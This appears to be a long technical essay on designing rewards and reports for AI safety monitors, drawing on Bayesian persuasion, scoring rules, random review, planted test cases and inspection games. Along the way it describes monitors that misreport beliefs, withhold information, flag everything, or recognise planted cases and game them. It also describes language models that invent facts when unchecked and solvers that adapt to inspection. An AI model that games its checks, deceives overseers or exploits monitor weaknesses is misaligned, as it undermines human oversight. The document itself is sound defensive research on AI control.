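A developer can look for these effects by comparing inspection time, attempted attacks and unprevented harm before and after an upgrade. If inspection time falls and harm rises, that would suggest the better monitor has displaced human effort. If attacks rise while inspection time stays the same, attackers have probably adapted. The monitor's error rates could improve in both cases, so they can't show whether the upgrade helped.

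## Should a monitor report everything it knows?

A monitor usually knows more than a flag conveys, such as how likely harm is, how bad it would be and where in the output to look. If the only question is whether an output is harmful, a monitor that aims for correct decisions should report everything it knows about that question. If outputs also differ in how harmful they are, leaving something out can lead a busy inspector to better decisions. A monitor with other aims may leave things out in ways that make the inspector worse off.

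### Committing to a message rule

Economists call the choice of what to tell someone *information design*. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) models a *sender* who commits to a rule for turning what they learn into messages. The *receiver* knows the rule, so they can use Bayes' theorem to infer what each message implies before acting.

In their example, 30% of defendants are guilty. A judge wants the right verdict, and a prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth. The judge convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor does best by reporting "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Half of the defendants reported as guilty are then actually guilty, so the judge convicts everyone reported, or 60% of all defendants. The judge knows how the prosecutor decides what to report, but is right no more often than if they acquitted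 everyone.

A monitor could treat an inspector the same way. Suppose the fixed costs are the same as before: 100 for a miss, 20 for a mistaken stop and 5 for an inspection. Suppose also that 100 of 10,000 outputs are harmful, and that the monitor knows exactly which ones but is rewarded only for the number of flags the inspector reads. The inspector reads flags if at least 5% are right, so the monitor flags the 100 harmful outputs and 1,900 harmless ones. Reading all 2,000 costs the inspector 10,000, the same as ignoring every flag. If the monitor flagged only the harmful outputs, the inspector could stop all 100 without reading them and lose nothing.

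The monitor's rule works only if the monitor is committed to it, and a developer can provide that commitment by fixing the monitor's threshold in advance. Kamenica (2019) argues that full commitment is close to how the real institution works in most applications of the theory.

Bloedel and Segal (2019) argue in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention* that commitment is valuable even when both sides want the same decisions, because without it the sender will exaggerate. The semi-aligned monitor exaggerated in this way by flagging everything, which hid what it knew.

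### When a simpler report leads to better decisions

In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) consider a sender who wants the receiver to decide well but doesn't count the receiver's effort in taking in the information. The receiver can ignore any part of what the sender provides. Full disclosure is always best for this sender if there are only two possible states of the world, but with three or more, withholding some information sometimes leads to better decisions.

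If an output can only be harmful or harmless, all information helps to tell which it is. The inspector may give it too little attention, but can't focus on the wrong distinction because there is only one. With three possibilities, the inspector can neglect a distinction that matters more to the sender than to the inspector.

*Optimal Attention Management* (2022) works through a case with three possibilities. In monitoring terms, suppose an output is harmless (−1), mildly harmful (0) or severely harmful (1). The inspector chooses a response anywhere between letting it through (−1) and stopping it (1). The inspector's loss is the squared difference between the response and the truth. Attention adds to this loss κ times the squared distance between the inspector's beliefs (a probability for each of the three possibilities) before and after reading the report.

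Telling two messages apart is worth the attention if

change in response ≥ √κ × distance between the two beliefs

The distance between being certain of one category and being certain of another is always √2. Distinguishing harmless from severe changes the response by 2, so it is worthwhile up to κ = 2, while distinguishing mild from severe changes it by 1, so it is worthwhile only up to κ = 0.5. Between those values of κ, an inspector who receives a full report no longer clearly separates mild cases from harmless or severe ones.

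The table applies these results to an invented case in which the three categories are equally common. The losses are average squared errors and exclude the cost of attention.

| κ | Loss with a full report | Best rule for the monitor | Loss with the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | Report everything | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | Call about a fifth of harmless and severe outputs mild | 0.14 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | Merge mild with one of its neighbours | 0.17 |
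| 1.8 | 0.22 | Merge most mild outputs with one neighbour, the rest with the other | 0.21 |
| Above 2 | 0.67 | No rule helps | 0.67 |

At κ = 1, an inspector with a full report saves effort by treating mild outputs as harmless half the time and as severe the other half. If the monitor merges the mild and severe categories, the inspector can no longer save effort this way. They must either read the two remaining labels properly or learn less than they would like, and reading them properly is worth the effort.

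This makes the inspector worse off, since they could have made the same distinction with the full report and chose not to. Their total loss, including attention, rises from 0.44 to 0.50. The change benefits a developer or a public that cares about the decisions but not about the inspector's time.

If harmless outputs are more common than severe ones, the best merger combines mild and severe, which gives an ordinary binary flag. With 90% harmless, 8% mild and 2% severe outputs, this is the best rule when κ is between about 0.65 and 0.86. So a binary flag can be the best report even when the monitor can distinguish mild from severe harm.

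The rule for κ = 0.8, under which the monitor deliberately calls some severe outputs mild, would be harder to defend. It depends on the squared loss, which treats underreacting to a severe output as no worse than overreacting to a harmless one. The model also assumes that the inspector can learn only from the monitor's report, but a real inspector can usually open the output.

### Hiding the top of the scale

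A monitor that wants every output stopped has a different reason to be vague. In Dall'Ara's model of an inattentive receiver, the sender (here, the monitor) always wants the receiver to act, and the receiver acts if they expect the state to be above a cutoff only they know. When the possible cutoffs cluster around one value, the sender does best with *upper censorship*, which reveals low states exactly and lumps the high ones together.

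Suppose severity is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and an inspector stops outputs whose expected severity is above 75. If the monitor reports each output's exact severity, the inspector stops 25% of outputs. If the monitor instead gives the same flag to every output above 60, the average severity of flagged outputs is 80, so the inspector stops all of them, which is 40% of outputs.

The effort of reading limits this vagueness, because people are less willing to read an uninformative report. Dall'Ara proves that the sender reveals more when attention takes a little effort than when it takes none. A sender that also values attention for its own sake may split the top group in two, as a monitor would if it labelled some outputs "severe" and others "critical".

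Rewarding attention doesn't reliably make senders more informative. In an experiment by the economist Serra-Garcia, people who earned more when they attracted attention passed on significantly less information, though it was no less accurate. Receivers who were interested enough to ask for more ended up knowing more, but most didn't ask and ended up knowing less. A monitor that is rewarded when inspectors open its flags might similarly learn to withhold information to get them to open more.

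### When cheaper checking leaves everyone worse off

An inspector who can check the output depends less on the monitor, but the monitor may respond by telling them less. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2026) studies a sender that gains whenever a receiver accepts its proposal and pays more to send more informative messages. Receivers see the message and can then pay to learn the truth. Here, the sender is a monitor that gains whenever the inspector stops an output, rightly or wrongly, and needs more computation to produce a more informative report.

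Easier checking affects such a monitor in two ways. After an alarming report, the inspector may check, find nothing wrong and let the output through, which gives the monitor an incentive to make its alarms more accurate. After a reassuring report, the inspector may check, find harm and stop the output. The monitor then gets the output stopped without the effort of gathering the information, so it has an incentive to leave the search for harm to the inspector.

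Suppose the monitor incurs a penalty equal to *g* times the variance of the inspector's belief after the report. If every inspector stops an unchecked output when harm is at least 50% likely, lowering the inspection cost never makes the monitor reveal less when *g* is below 2, and never makes it reveal more when *g* is above 2. If inspectors' cutoffs are instead spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two effects cancel exactly, and the monitor reports nothing whenever *g* is above 0.

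Lukyanov and Safaryan also find a region in which cheaper checking hurts both sides. Let π be the base rate, and let the cost of a check vary evenly between zero and 1/*r*, so that a higher *r* means cheaper checks. If inspectors' cutoffs all lie close to 50%, the region is

2 < *g* < 4(1 − π) and 4π < *r* < 4 − *g*

When *r* rises from there to 2, inspectors check more often. Yet every type of inspector ends up less informed and worse off on average, and so does the monitor.

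In an invented example inside this region, 10% of outputs are harmful, *g* is 2.5, and *r* rises from 1 to 2. The inspector loses 1 for each mistake. The figures are per 1,000 outputs.

| | Checks cost up to 1 | Checks cost up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's report | 200 flags, half of them right | Nothing |
| Outputs checked | 100 | 200 |
| Harmful outputs missed | 0 | 80 |
| Harmless outputs stopped | 50 | 0 |
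| Spending on checks | 25 | 10 |
| Inspector's total loss | 75 | 90 |
| Monitor's payoff | 50 | 20 |

When checks are expensive, the inspector stops half of the flagged outputs without reading them, and the monitor profits from the mistaken stops. When checks are cheap, the inspector would check all 200 flags and stop only the 100 harmful outputs. The monitor would earn 100 from those stops but spend 100 on its information, so it would make nothing. It does better by reporting nothing and collecting payment for the 20 stops that inspectors make on their own.

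In the earlier case, where easier inspection led a semi-aligned monitor to flag everything, the monitor stopped using information it already had, whereas here it stops acquiring information. A developer can prevent this by paying for the monitor's computation instead of deducting it from the monitor's reward. Lukyanov and Safaryan cite a model by Matysková and Montes in which information is free for the sender and the receiver can learn as much or as little as they like. With two states and two actions, making learning easier never hurts the receiver in that model.

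Inspectors can also share what they find, so that each check informs all of them. Each inspector then checks less, because someone else may do it, and they can even know less between them as a result. But for a given report from the monitor, every type of inspector is better off on average, because they have less checking to do.

### Monitors that cannot commit

Economists call messages *cheap talk* when the sender loses nothing by sending them and nobody can verify them. If the monitor whose goal is to have its flags read could not commit to a flagging rule, it would flag all 10,000 outputs as soon as the inspector started reading flags, so in equilibrium the inspector reads none.

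Suppose a detector exposes some of the false flags before the inspector reads them. Kitano and Yanagita (2026), in *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion*, list earlier models of such lie detection, some with a sender that commits fully and others with limited commitment. In the invented example, the two cases lead to different behaviour but leave the inspector equally well off:

- A monitor that can commit responds to a detector that exposes half of its false flags by sending twice as many. The inspector still has 2,000 to read and still gains nothing.
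- A monitor that can't commit flags everything. With the same detector, only 2% of the remaining flags are right, so the inspector ignores them.

The inspector gains only when the detector exposes more than 81% of false flags. Above that level, both monitors flag everything, and all the information comes from the detector. If the detector exposes 95%, the inspector has 595 flags to read and saves about 7,000 compared with ignoring them.

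A penalty for exposed lies works with much weaker detection. If the detector exposes one false flag in ten, a fine of more than nine times the reward for a read flag makes false flags unprofitable.

Verifiable evidence can also replace commitment. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) considers a sender who privately runs several tests and shows the receiver only the results it likes. The receiver can verify those results but doesn't know how many tests the sender ran. Under fairly general conditions, this sender does as well as one with full commitment.

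In their example, a product is good with probability 50%, and the customer buys if that probability is at least 75%. The number of tests the seller can run is random and averages two. A good product always passes the seller's test, and a bad one passes 20% of the time. The seller shows the customer a pass if any test produces one. One pass would normally mean an 83% chance that the product is good, but the customer knows the seller may have hidden failures and lowers this to 75%, which is just enough to buy. An inspector should likewise discount the evidence from a monitor that runs many checks and reports only the most alarming result.

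*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested how language models handle messages that the receiver can only partly verify. One model, the sender, described a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car. Another, the receiver, had to work out 12 or 24 facts about the applicant, claim or car. The receiver could check up to half of these facts, but it had to pay for each check and had a limited number of checks. Five models played both roles against each other.

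Mahmud and colleagues reran one pairing with different rules. When the receiver could check nothing, the sender invented and exaggerated much more. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about anything the sender mentioned, the sender mostly stopped inventing facts and left out unfavourable ones. The receiver judged the facts best with automatic checking and worst with no checking. This fits the theory, but it comes from a single pair of models, and the sender's instructions rewarded persuasion. A monitor that gains nothing from persuading might not behave this way.

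Knowing when to check mattered as much as judging well. In the smaller games, GPT-4.1-mini was about as accurate as the other receivers but spent more than twice as much on checks as any of them. Its average payoff was −0.20, while the others earned between 0.36 and 0.56. Mahmud and colleagues gave the Grok 4.1 receiver a summary of how often the most successful receivers had checked each fact and how much they had spent. Grok then spent up to 19% less on checks with no loss of accuracy.

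They conclude that skill as a sender and skill as a receiver are "largely inverse". That holds for four of the five models, but GPT-4.1-mini was the worst at both, so a model that argues badly may also inspect badly.

### A flag, a score or an explanation

A developer must choose whether the monitor sends a bare flag, a *suspicion score* (its probability that the output is harmful) or a written explanation. If the only question is whether the output is harmful, the result for questions with two possible answers favours the score, because it contains everything the monitor knows about that question. The score helps more when the flag's cutoff would have suited the inspector poorly.

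Suppose a monitor sorts 1,000 outputs into three groups: 50 with a 90% chance of harm, 150 with a 20% chance and 800 with a 2% chance. With the same fixed costs as before, an inspector who sees the scores blocks the first group without reading it, inspects the second and ignores the third.

| Monitor's report | Inspector's total cost |
|---|---|
| Score for every output | 2,450 |
| Flag on the top two groups | 2,600 |
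| Flag on the top group only | 4,700 |
| Flag on everything | 5,000 |

The score is only slightly better than a flag with a good cutoff, but much better than one with a bad cutoff. It also lets inspectors with different costs use different cutoffs. For example, an inspector who loses 500 from a miss would also want to read the third group. Dall'Ara's results suggest that inspectors don't need separately tailored reports, since a single signal can lead each type of receiver to the same choices as a menu of signals would.

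Leaving things out is most likely to help in a written explanation, because it covers several questions at once. An explanation also takes time to read. In the fixed-cost example, suppose reading one costs 1. If it identifies the exact line that looks wrong, and this cuts the cost of the remaining inspection from 5 to 2, the minimum precision at which flags are worth inspecting falls from 5% to 3%. If it only restates the monitor's suspicion, inspection costs 6 in total and the minimum rises to 6%. An explanation should therefore begin with whatever the inspector can check fastest, since one that only argues for its conclusion is close to cheap talk.

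The monitor can also show its assessment for some outputs and withhold it for others. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, trained software to choose when to show people an AI's advice. The software estimates how likely people are to be wrong with and without the advice, and shows it where the expected improvement is largest, up to a fixed budget. It withholds advice that seems likely to make a decision worse, even if budget remains.

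The first test of this used decisions recorded in earlier experiments. People sorting legitimate emails from fraudulent ones were right about 79% of the time without advice and 76% with advice on every email. Showing advice on at most 30% of emails raised accuracy to about 81%. A simpler rule that showed advice on the most uncertain cases never did better than showing none, because advice doesn't necessarily help with difficult cases. For noisy photographs, accuracy was about 77% without advice, 85% with advice every time and 86% at best with selective advice.

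Giacchetta and colleagues then recruited 545 people to sort 20 emails or photographs each. The software decided when to show advice to half of them, and the other half chose for themselves when to see it.

| | Software chooses | Person chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs: correct answers | 80% | 77% |
| Photographs: advice followed | 91% | 93% |
| Emails: correct answers | 82% | 83% |
| Emails: advice followed | 85% | 96% |

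The software's choices improved accuracy on photographs (p = 0.025) but made no detectable difference on emails. Giacchetta and colleagues suggest that people were less willing to follow advice they hadn't asked for. If participants had followed all the advice the software showed them, their accuracy on emails would have been 85%. But people probably ask for advice when they are unsure and ready to take it, which could explain why they followed requested advice more often. Showing the same advice on the same emails, and randomizing whether people had to ask for it, would separate the two explanations.

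## Which rewards make a monitor flag when it should?

A monitor flags when it should if its rewards favor flagging exactly when an output is suspicious enough to be worth inspecting. A designer can achieve this by balancing the reward for catching a harmful output and the penalties for false alarms and misses. Misses can be found only if someone also reviews outputs the monitor didn't flag. When harmful outputs are rare, even well-balanced rewards give the monitor little reason to examine outputs carefully. Better scoring rules can strengthen that incentive, as can planted cases whose answers the designer already knows.

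### The flagging threshold

Suppose a monitor earns *R* for a catch and pays *F* for a false alarm. A reviewer reads a random share *r* of the unflagged outputs, and the monitor pays *M* for each miss the reviewer finds. If the monitor puts the chance of harm at *p*, its expected score is:

- *pR* − (1 − *p*)*F* if it flags the output
- −*prM* if it doesn't

Flagging therefore pays when

*p* > *F*/(*R* + *F* + *rM*)

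The designer should set the right-hand side equal to the inspector's own threshold, which was 5% in the fixed-cost example. If *F* is 1 and *R* is 9, *rM* has to be 10. The penalty per miss, *M*, is then 100 if the reviewer reads 10% of unflagged outputs, or 1,000 if the reviewer reads 1%. The table shows what happens when a term is missing.

| Rewards | Threshold | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
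| *R* = 9, *F* = 1, *rM* = 10 | 5% | Flags what the inspector wants to read |
| Reward for catches only | 0% | Flags everything |
| Charge for false alarms only | 100% | Flags nothing |
| *R* = 9, *F* = 1, no review | 10% | Passes outputs with a 5–10% chance of harm |
| Penalty for misses only | 0% | Flags everything |

Without any review, the designer could still get a 5% threshold by raising *R* to 19, because *R* and *rM* affect the threshold only through their sum. But review also helps in training. A monitor that has stopped flagging some kind of harm never earns the reward that would teach it to start again, and without review nobody learns that it is missing anything. A penalty for misses found by review can correct the monitor even if it never flags.

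### Random review of unflagged outputs

Agarwal and colleagues propose a training protocol along these lines. An auditor that takes few resources to run screens each answer, and a judge that takes many more, such as a person or a debate between models, decides whether the answer is wrong. The judge examines every flagged answer, and each unflagged one with probability ρ (the *r* above). The random draw happens after the answer and flag are fixed, and neither the auditor nor the system that wrote the answer has access to it.

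Rewards depend only on the flag and the judge's verdict, because nobody observes the truth directly. A judged answer can be a successful catch, an unsuccessful flag, an exposed miss or a confirmed pass. An answer the judge never saw has no verdict, and Agarwal and colleagues warn against recording it as correct.

The judged answers are not a representative sample, because they include every flagged answer but only some of the others. To correct for this, the designer divides each judged answer's value by the probability that the judge would see it. If the judge reviews 10% of unflagged answers, each one reviewed counts ten times. The first monitor in the 10,000-output example flagged 585 outputs and missed 10 harmful ones. On average, its results would be as follows.

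| | Outputs judged | Harmful outputs found | Harmful outputs after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 585 | 90 | 90 |
| Unflagged | 942 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 1,527 | 91 | 100 |

Before reweighting, 6% of outputs appear harmful and the monitor appears to catch 99% of them. Reweighting recovers the true figures, which are 1% and 90%.

The correction is right on average but can be far off in any one sample. With 10% review, the reviewer has a 35% chance of finding none of the 10 misses, which makes the monitor appear perfect. With 1% review, that chance rises to 90%, and if the reviewer finds one miss, it counts as 100 and the estimated catch rate falls to 47%.

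Rare review also makes training less reliable. A penalty of 1,000 at 1% review gives the same threshold as a penalty of 100 at 10%, but the larger penalty occurs much less often. Training algorithms often limit how far a single extreme score can change a model. If this capped the effective penalty at 100, *rM* would be 1 at 1% review, and the threshold would be 9% instead of 5%.

Reviewing more unflagged outputs costs more than the harm it prevents. Reading 942 of them at a cost of 5 each comes to about 4,700 and finds one harmful output, which would have cost 100. An inspector who promises to do this review may therefore not keep the promise.

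Flags that are very likely to be correct raise a similar problem. When the chance of harm is above 75%, the inspector does best to block the output without reading it, but then there is no verdict on which to base the monitor's reward. A monitor could exploit this by claiming to be certain about every output. The inspector could also read a random share of these flagged outputs and weight them in the same way.

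### When the judge makes mistakes

Reweighting recovers the result of having the judge check every answer, but the judge may be wrong. Suppose it recognises every harmful output but also labels 1% of harmless ones harmful. In the example, for every harmful output the monitor missed, the judge would wrongly count about nine harmless ones as misses. The monitor's estimated catch rate would then be 48%, although its true rate is 90%.

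The monitor's behaviour also changes, because its rewards depend on the judge's verdict. It flags an output when the judge has more than a 5% chance of calling it harmful. If the judge wrongly calls 1% of harmless outputs harmful, the monitor flags anything with more than a 4% chance of harm. If that error rate rises to 5%, the monitor does best to flag everything.

Overlooking harm has a milder effect. If the judge misses one in five harmful outputs but never condemns a harmless one, the monitor's threshold rises to 6.25%. This is the right threshold if the judge is also the inspector, since an inspector who misses that many harmful outputs should start reading at that level.

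Agarwal and colleagues point out that a judge may be less accurate on flagged answers than on answers in general, and that error rates can drift as the models adapt. If the judge and the monitor made the same mistakes, as two copies of one model might, review wouldn't expose the misses they share. The protocol is only a proposal so far. In the paper's experiments with language models, the auditor checks program code, and tests determine whether the code is correct.

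### Paying for effort

So far we have assumed that the monitor knows each output's chance of harm without any work. With the rewards above and a base rate of 1%, a monitor that examines every output and makes no mistakes earns an average of 0.09 per output from its catches, while one that examines nothing and never flags loses an average of 0.10 per output from exposed misses. Examining every output without mistakes therefore gains the monitor only 0.19 per output, or 0.019 if the base rate is 0.1%.

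Training penalises a model's effort only if the reward includes a deduction for it, for example for long reasoning. If that deduction is more than 0.19 per output, training favours the silent monitor. Even without a deduction, the training signal is weak, because the careful monitor and the silent one score differently on only one output in 100. If training used random batches of 64 outputs, more than half of the batches would contain no harmful output.

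Multiplying *R*, *F* and *M* by ten would keep the threshold at 5% and raise the value of examination to 1.9. If scores have a fixed range, the designer can't do this and has to use the available range more effectively.

### Scoring rules

A *scoring rule* rewards a reported probability once the truth is known. It is *proper* if reporting one's true belief always gives the best expected score. The best-known example is the quadratic rule, which gives a score of 1 − (θ − *q*)², where *q* is the reported probability of harm, and θ is 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it isn't. A monitor that puts the chance of harm at 20% has an expected score of 0.84 if it reports 20%, 0.80 if it reports zero and 0.75 if it reports 50%.

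Some plausible scoring rules are improper, meaning that a monitor can expect a higher reward for misreporting its belief. If the reward were 1 minus the distance between the report and the truth, instead of 1 minus the squared distance, a monitor that believed there was a 20% chance of a problem would expect 0.68 from reporting 20% and 0.80 from reporting zero. Training under that rule would teach it to hide its uncertainty.

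A proper scoring rule rewards honest reporting, but it may do little to reward the work of finding something to report. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) look for the proper rule with the largest difference in expected score between someone who makes the effort to learn and someone who just reports the prior probability. They took up the question because the quadratic rule had failed in their own classes, where students are marked on how well they grade one another's work.

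For predicting a single quantity, the best rule depends only on whether the report is above or below the prior. Li and colleagues call it *V-shaped* because the expected score is lowest for someone who still believes the prior and rises in a straight line on either side. For a monitor with a 1% base rate, this means setting the threshold for flagging at a 1% probability, so a correct flag gains 99 times as much as a false alarm loses.

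The table compares three rules whose scores all lie between 0 and 1. It gives the average gain from examining an output, for a perfect monitor and for one that catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly suspects 5% of harmless ones.

| Scoring rule | Perfect monitor | Imperfect monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.0099 | 0.0013 |
| Flag with a 5% threshold | 0.0100 | 0.0064 |
| Flag with a 1% threshold (V-shaped) | 0.0100 | 0.0085 |

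The choice between the quadratic and V-shaped rules hardly matters for a perfect monitor. But the imperfect monitor's suspicions are right only 15.4% of the time, and the quadratic rule gives it little reward for raising its estimate from 1% to 15.4%. The V-shaped rule rewards the monitor's effort more than six times as much.

However, a monitor with a 1% threshold would also flag outputs with a 2% or 3% chance of harm, which the inspector doesn't want to read. The 5% threshold keeps about three quarters of the incentive and produces the right flags, so it seems the better choice here.

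The V-shaped rule also gives the monitor no reason to distinguish a 10% chance of harm from a 90% one. A designer who wants informative scores can mix in some of the quadratic rule, though this somewhat weakens the monitor's incentive to put in effort. The quadratic rule is also reasonable when the designer doesn't know the base rate. Li and colleagues prove that no rule chosen without that knowledge can have a worst case more than 32 times as good as the quadratic rule's, though this is a weak guarantee.

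#### Several questions at once

After reading an output once, a monitor may be able to answer several questions about it, such as whether it leaks data, deletes files or contains a bug. Li and colleagues show that it is often much better to score the monitor on one answer, which it chooses after reading, than to average its scores on all of them.

Suppose there are ten questions, each with a 50% chance of "yes", and a reading has a 10% chance of settling each one. If scores run from 0 to 1 and are averaged over the ten questions, the reading is worth 0.05. Letting the monitor choose which question is scored raises that to 0.33, because the reading has a 65% chance of settling at least one.

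*Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) considers someone who works on each question separately and can skip some of them. For one question with a 50% prior, suppose the work costs *c* and reveals the answer with probability *p*. The cheapest rule that makes the work worthwhile pays 2*c*/*p* for a correct answer, *c*/*p* for "don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. If the work costs 1 and succeeds half the time, those payments are 4, 2 and 0. Guessing without doing the work then earns 2 on average, the same as doing the work and subtracting its cost. Scaling up both nonzero payments slightly makes doing the work the better choice.

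Rewarding effort requires a much higher maximum score when few outputs are harmful. If examination always reveals the answer, the maximum score must be at least 2*c* when half of the outputs are harmful, and at least 100*c* when 1% are.

Finding the best scoring rule is computationally hard when there are many questions and a limit on the total score. Hartline and colleagues prove that one of two simple rules always achieves at least a fixed fraction of the best possible result. The first adds up the scores for the separate questions and caps the total at the limit. The second gives the full score if the answers meet a set standard and nothing otherwise. The first rule works well when the total is predictable, for example because most of the work succeeds, and the second is for cases where it isn't. The proofs assume that every question starts with a 50% chance of either answer, so they don't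 directly cover a search for rare harm.

### Planted cases

A designer can plant harmful outputs instead of waiting for rare ones to occur. Companies that pay people to label data similarly mix *gold questions*, which have known answers, in with the ordinary ones.

In the 10,000-output example, planting 421 harmful outputs would raise the share of harmful outputs from 1% to 5% and the value of perfect examination from 0.19 to 0.95 per output. The designer also knows about every planted output the monitor misses without review, so a penalty of 10 for each of these misses has the same expected value as a penalty of 100 at a 10% review rate.

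Planting lowers the monitor's real threshold for flagging, because a monitor that learns from the new mixture will overestimate how common harm is. An output with a real 1% chance of harm looks like one with a 5% chance, so the monitor starts to flag it. To keep the real threshold at 5%, the designer has to raise the penalty for a false alarm from 1 to about 5.2, the factor by which planting raised the odds of harm.

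*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports a rule of thumb for estimating how good a worker is, which is to use as many gold questions as the square root of the number of labels the worker provides. A worker who provides 10,000 labels would get 100 gold questions. The designer may need many more gold questions to give the worker a reason to look for harmful outputs if those are only a small part of the job.

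*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies how annotators' effort changes when a company pays them a bonus for passing a test made of golden questions, whose answers it already knows. In an ordinary statistical test, errors become exponentially rarer as the number of questions *n* grows. When annotators choose their effort with the test in mind, the rate is only 1/√(*n* log *n*), so going from 100 questions to 10,000 improves the result by a factor of about 14.

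This result depends on annotators disliking risk. Liu and colleagues note that a single test question would be enough if annotators cared only about average pay, presumably because the company could attach a very large reward to it. In theory, a model trained to maximize its average score is closer to that case. But a large reward that depends on one question would make training very noisy, so the model probably still needs many planted cases.

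Liu and colleagues recommend gold questions that have a highly certain answer and look like the ordinary questions. Certainty matters because people reasonably disagree about which of two chatbot answers is better, so a careful annotator could fail a test made of such comparisons. In an experiment with paid online workers, these gold questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than the usual attention checks, which tell annotators to give a particular answer.

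### When planted cases fail

The two conditions can conflict for a monitor. The planted cases with the most certain answers are likely to be blatant, such as a command that deletes everything. A monitor could catch all of these and still miss the ambiguous cases that matter most, and its score on the planted cases would not reveal this.

Planted cases also stop working when the monitor can recognise them. It can then flag every planted output, examine nothing else and earn a perfect score. According to *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021), workers can identify gold questions collectively and give them more attention. This is easier when the requester reuses a small set. A monitor trained repeatedly on the same planted outputs could similarly memorise them. Generating new gold questions automatically makes reuse easier to avoid, but the questions may share a recognisable style.

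Airport security shows how hard it is to make planted cases realistic. Many airports insert stored X-ray images of weapons and bombs into images of real bags, to show screeners threats more often, give them feedback and measure how many they catch. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum catch rate must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged that 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others, such as a gun on top of a small purse, were in places where no attacker would hide them. These problems affected 65% of images that showed the threat among loose items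 in a tray, but only 8% of those that showed it in a bag.

Screeners at that airport caught 88% of planted threats. If they had recognised all of the unrealistic images and caught every one, their catch rate on the rest would have been 82%. This assumption is extreme, since a screener with time to study an image may notice flaws they would miss at work. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the system still serves its purpose. They also warn that screeners might learn to look for the flaws instead of for weapons, and training could teach a monitor to do the same. The same doubt applies to the planted commands and synthetic attacks that Anthropic and OpenAI used to test their monitors.

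Finally, a designer can plant only the kinds of harm they have thought of. Random review of real outputs can also find other kinds, if the reviewer recognises them, so planted cases can't fully replace random review.

### Paying for catches or for the absence of misses

If the base rate of harm is fixed, the relative size of *R* and *rM* doesn't affect the monitor's threshold or its incentive to examine outputs, as long as their sum stays the same. Their relative size does matter if good monitoring makes harm rarer, because the monitor then has less harm to catch.

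*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) analyses this problem for companies that audit AI developers. An auditor can either do a cheap audit that detects nothing or invest in thorough methods. In the main example, thorough methods reduce the auditor's profit by 1 and detect unsafe development 60% of the time. Developers see which kind of auditor they have before deciding how safe to be. The government can't tell which auditors are thorough, so it can only pay them according to what is discovered.

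Under *adversarial incentives*, the government pays for each unsafe developer that an auditor catches. Under *vigilant incentives*, it always pays the auditor, but takes the money back if it finds that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. The table shows the auditor's profit when the payment is 1.2.

| Developers' behaviour | Paid per catch: thorough | Paid per catch: cheap | Vigilant: thorough | Vigilant: cheap |
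|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most because it describes developers whom a good auditor can deter. Under pay per catch, a thorough auditor finds nothing and loses its investment, however high the payment. Under vigilant incentives, the thorough auditor keeps its payment and the cheap one loses it.

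Bova et al. also simulate 50 auditors and 50 developers who tend to copy their more successful peers. With pay per catch, auditors learn not to invest, and developers stay unsafe when society would prefer them to be safe. With vigilant incentives, many but not all auditors invest. If developers become safe whatever the auditor does, a less thorough audit earns 1.2 and a thorough one 0.2. Auditors then grow careless, and unsafe behaviour can return.

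The same reasoning applies to a monitor's rewards. Suppose a system produces harmful outputs 4% of the time if its monitor is inattentive, but never if the monitor is careful. The careful monitor has no catches and no misses, so it scores zero. With *R* = 19 and no penalty for misses, an inattentive monitor that never flags also scores zero, so it gains nothing by being careful. With *R* = 0 and *rM* = 19, it loses 0.76 per output. With the earlier mixture of *R* = 9 and *rM* = 10, it loses 0.40. Bova et al. likewise find that mixing pay per catch into vigilant incentives only weakens them.

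Pay per catch may also encourage false accusations. In an earlier version of *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) warn that auditors could fake or exaggerate their findings, especially when developers are safe and there is nothing real to find. They add that a reputation system can have the same effect if it ranks auditors by how much unsafe behaviour they report.

Vigilant incentives need changes before they would suit a monitor, including a charge for false alarms. The auditors in the model never accuse a safe developer by mistake, so nothing discourages false alarms. Without that charge, a monitor paid this way would flag everything, like the banks that faced heavy fines for failing to report.

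The model also assumes that the government discovers every failure. If it discovered only one in ten, an auditor that skipped the thorough audit would usually keep its payment, and the payment would have to exceed 10 instead of 1 to make thorough audits worthwhile. Bova et al. accept that the government would need to be good at monitoring AI itself. With an AI monitor, random review and planted cases have to reveal the failures.

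## What happens when the monitored system adapts to inspection?

If training adjusts both the monitored system and the monitor, the share of harmful outputs depends on how often the monitor checks, and the monitor's incentive to check depends on that share. Heavier penalties for misbehaviour can then reduce checking and leave misbehaviour unchanged. To reduce misbehaviour, a designer may have to change the monitor's rewards instead. These results come from a simple game, and some reverse if the monitor commits to a checking rate first.

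### The inspection game

In an *inspection game*, one player decides whether to break a rule and another decides whether to check. In Agarwal and colleagues' version, the monitored system is a *solver*, a model that answers questions, and the monitor is an *auditor* that can send the solver's answers to a judge. The solver may gain from misbehaving because ordinary training can reward a persuasive wrong answer more than an admission of uncertainty.

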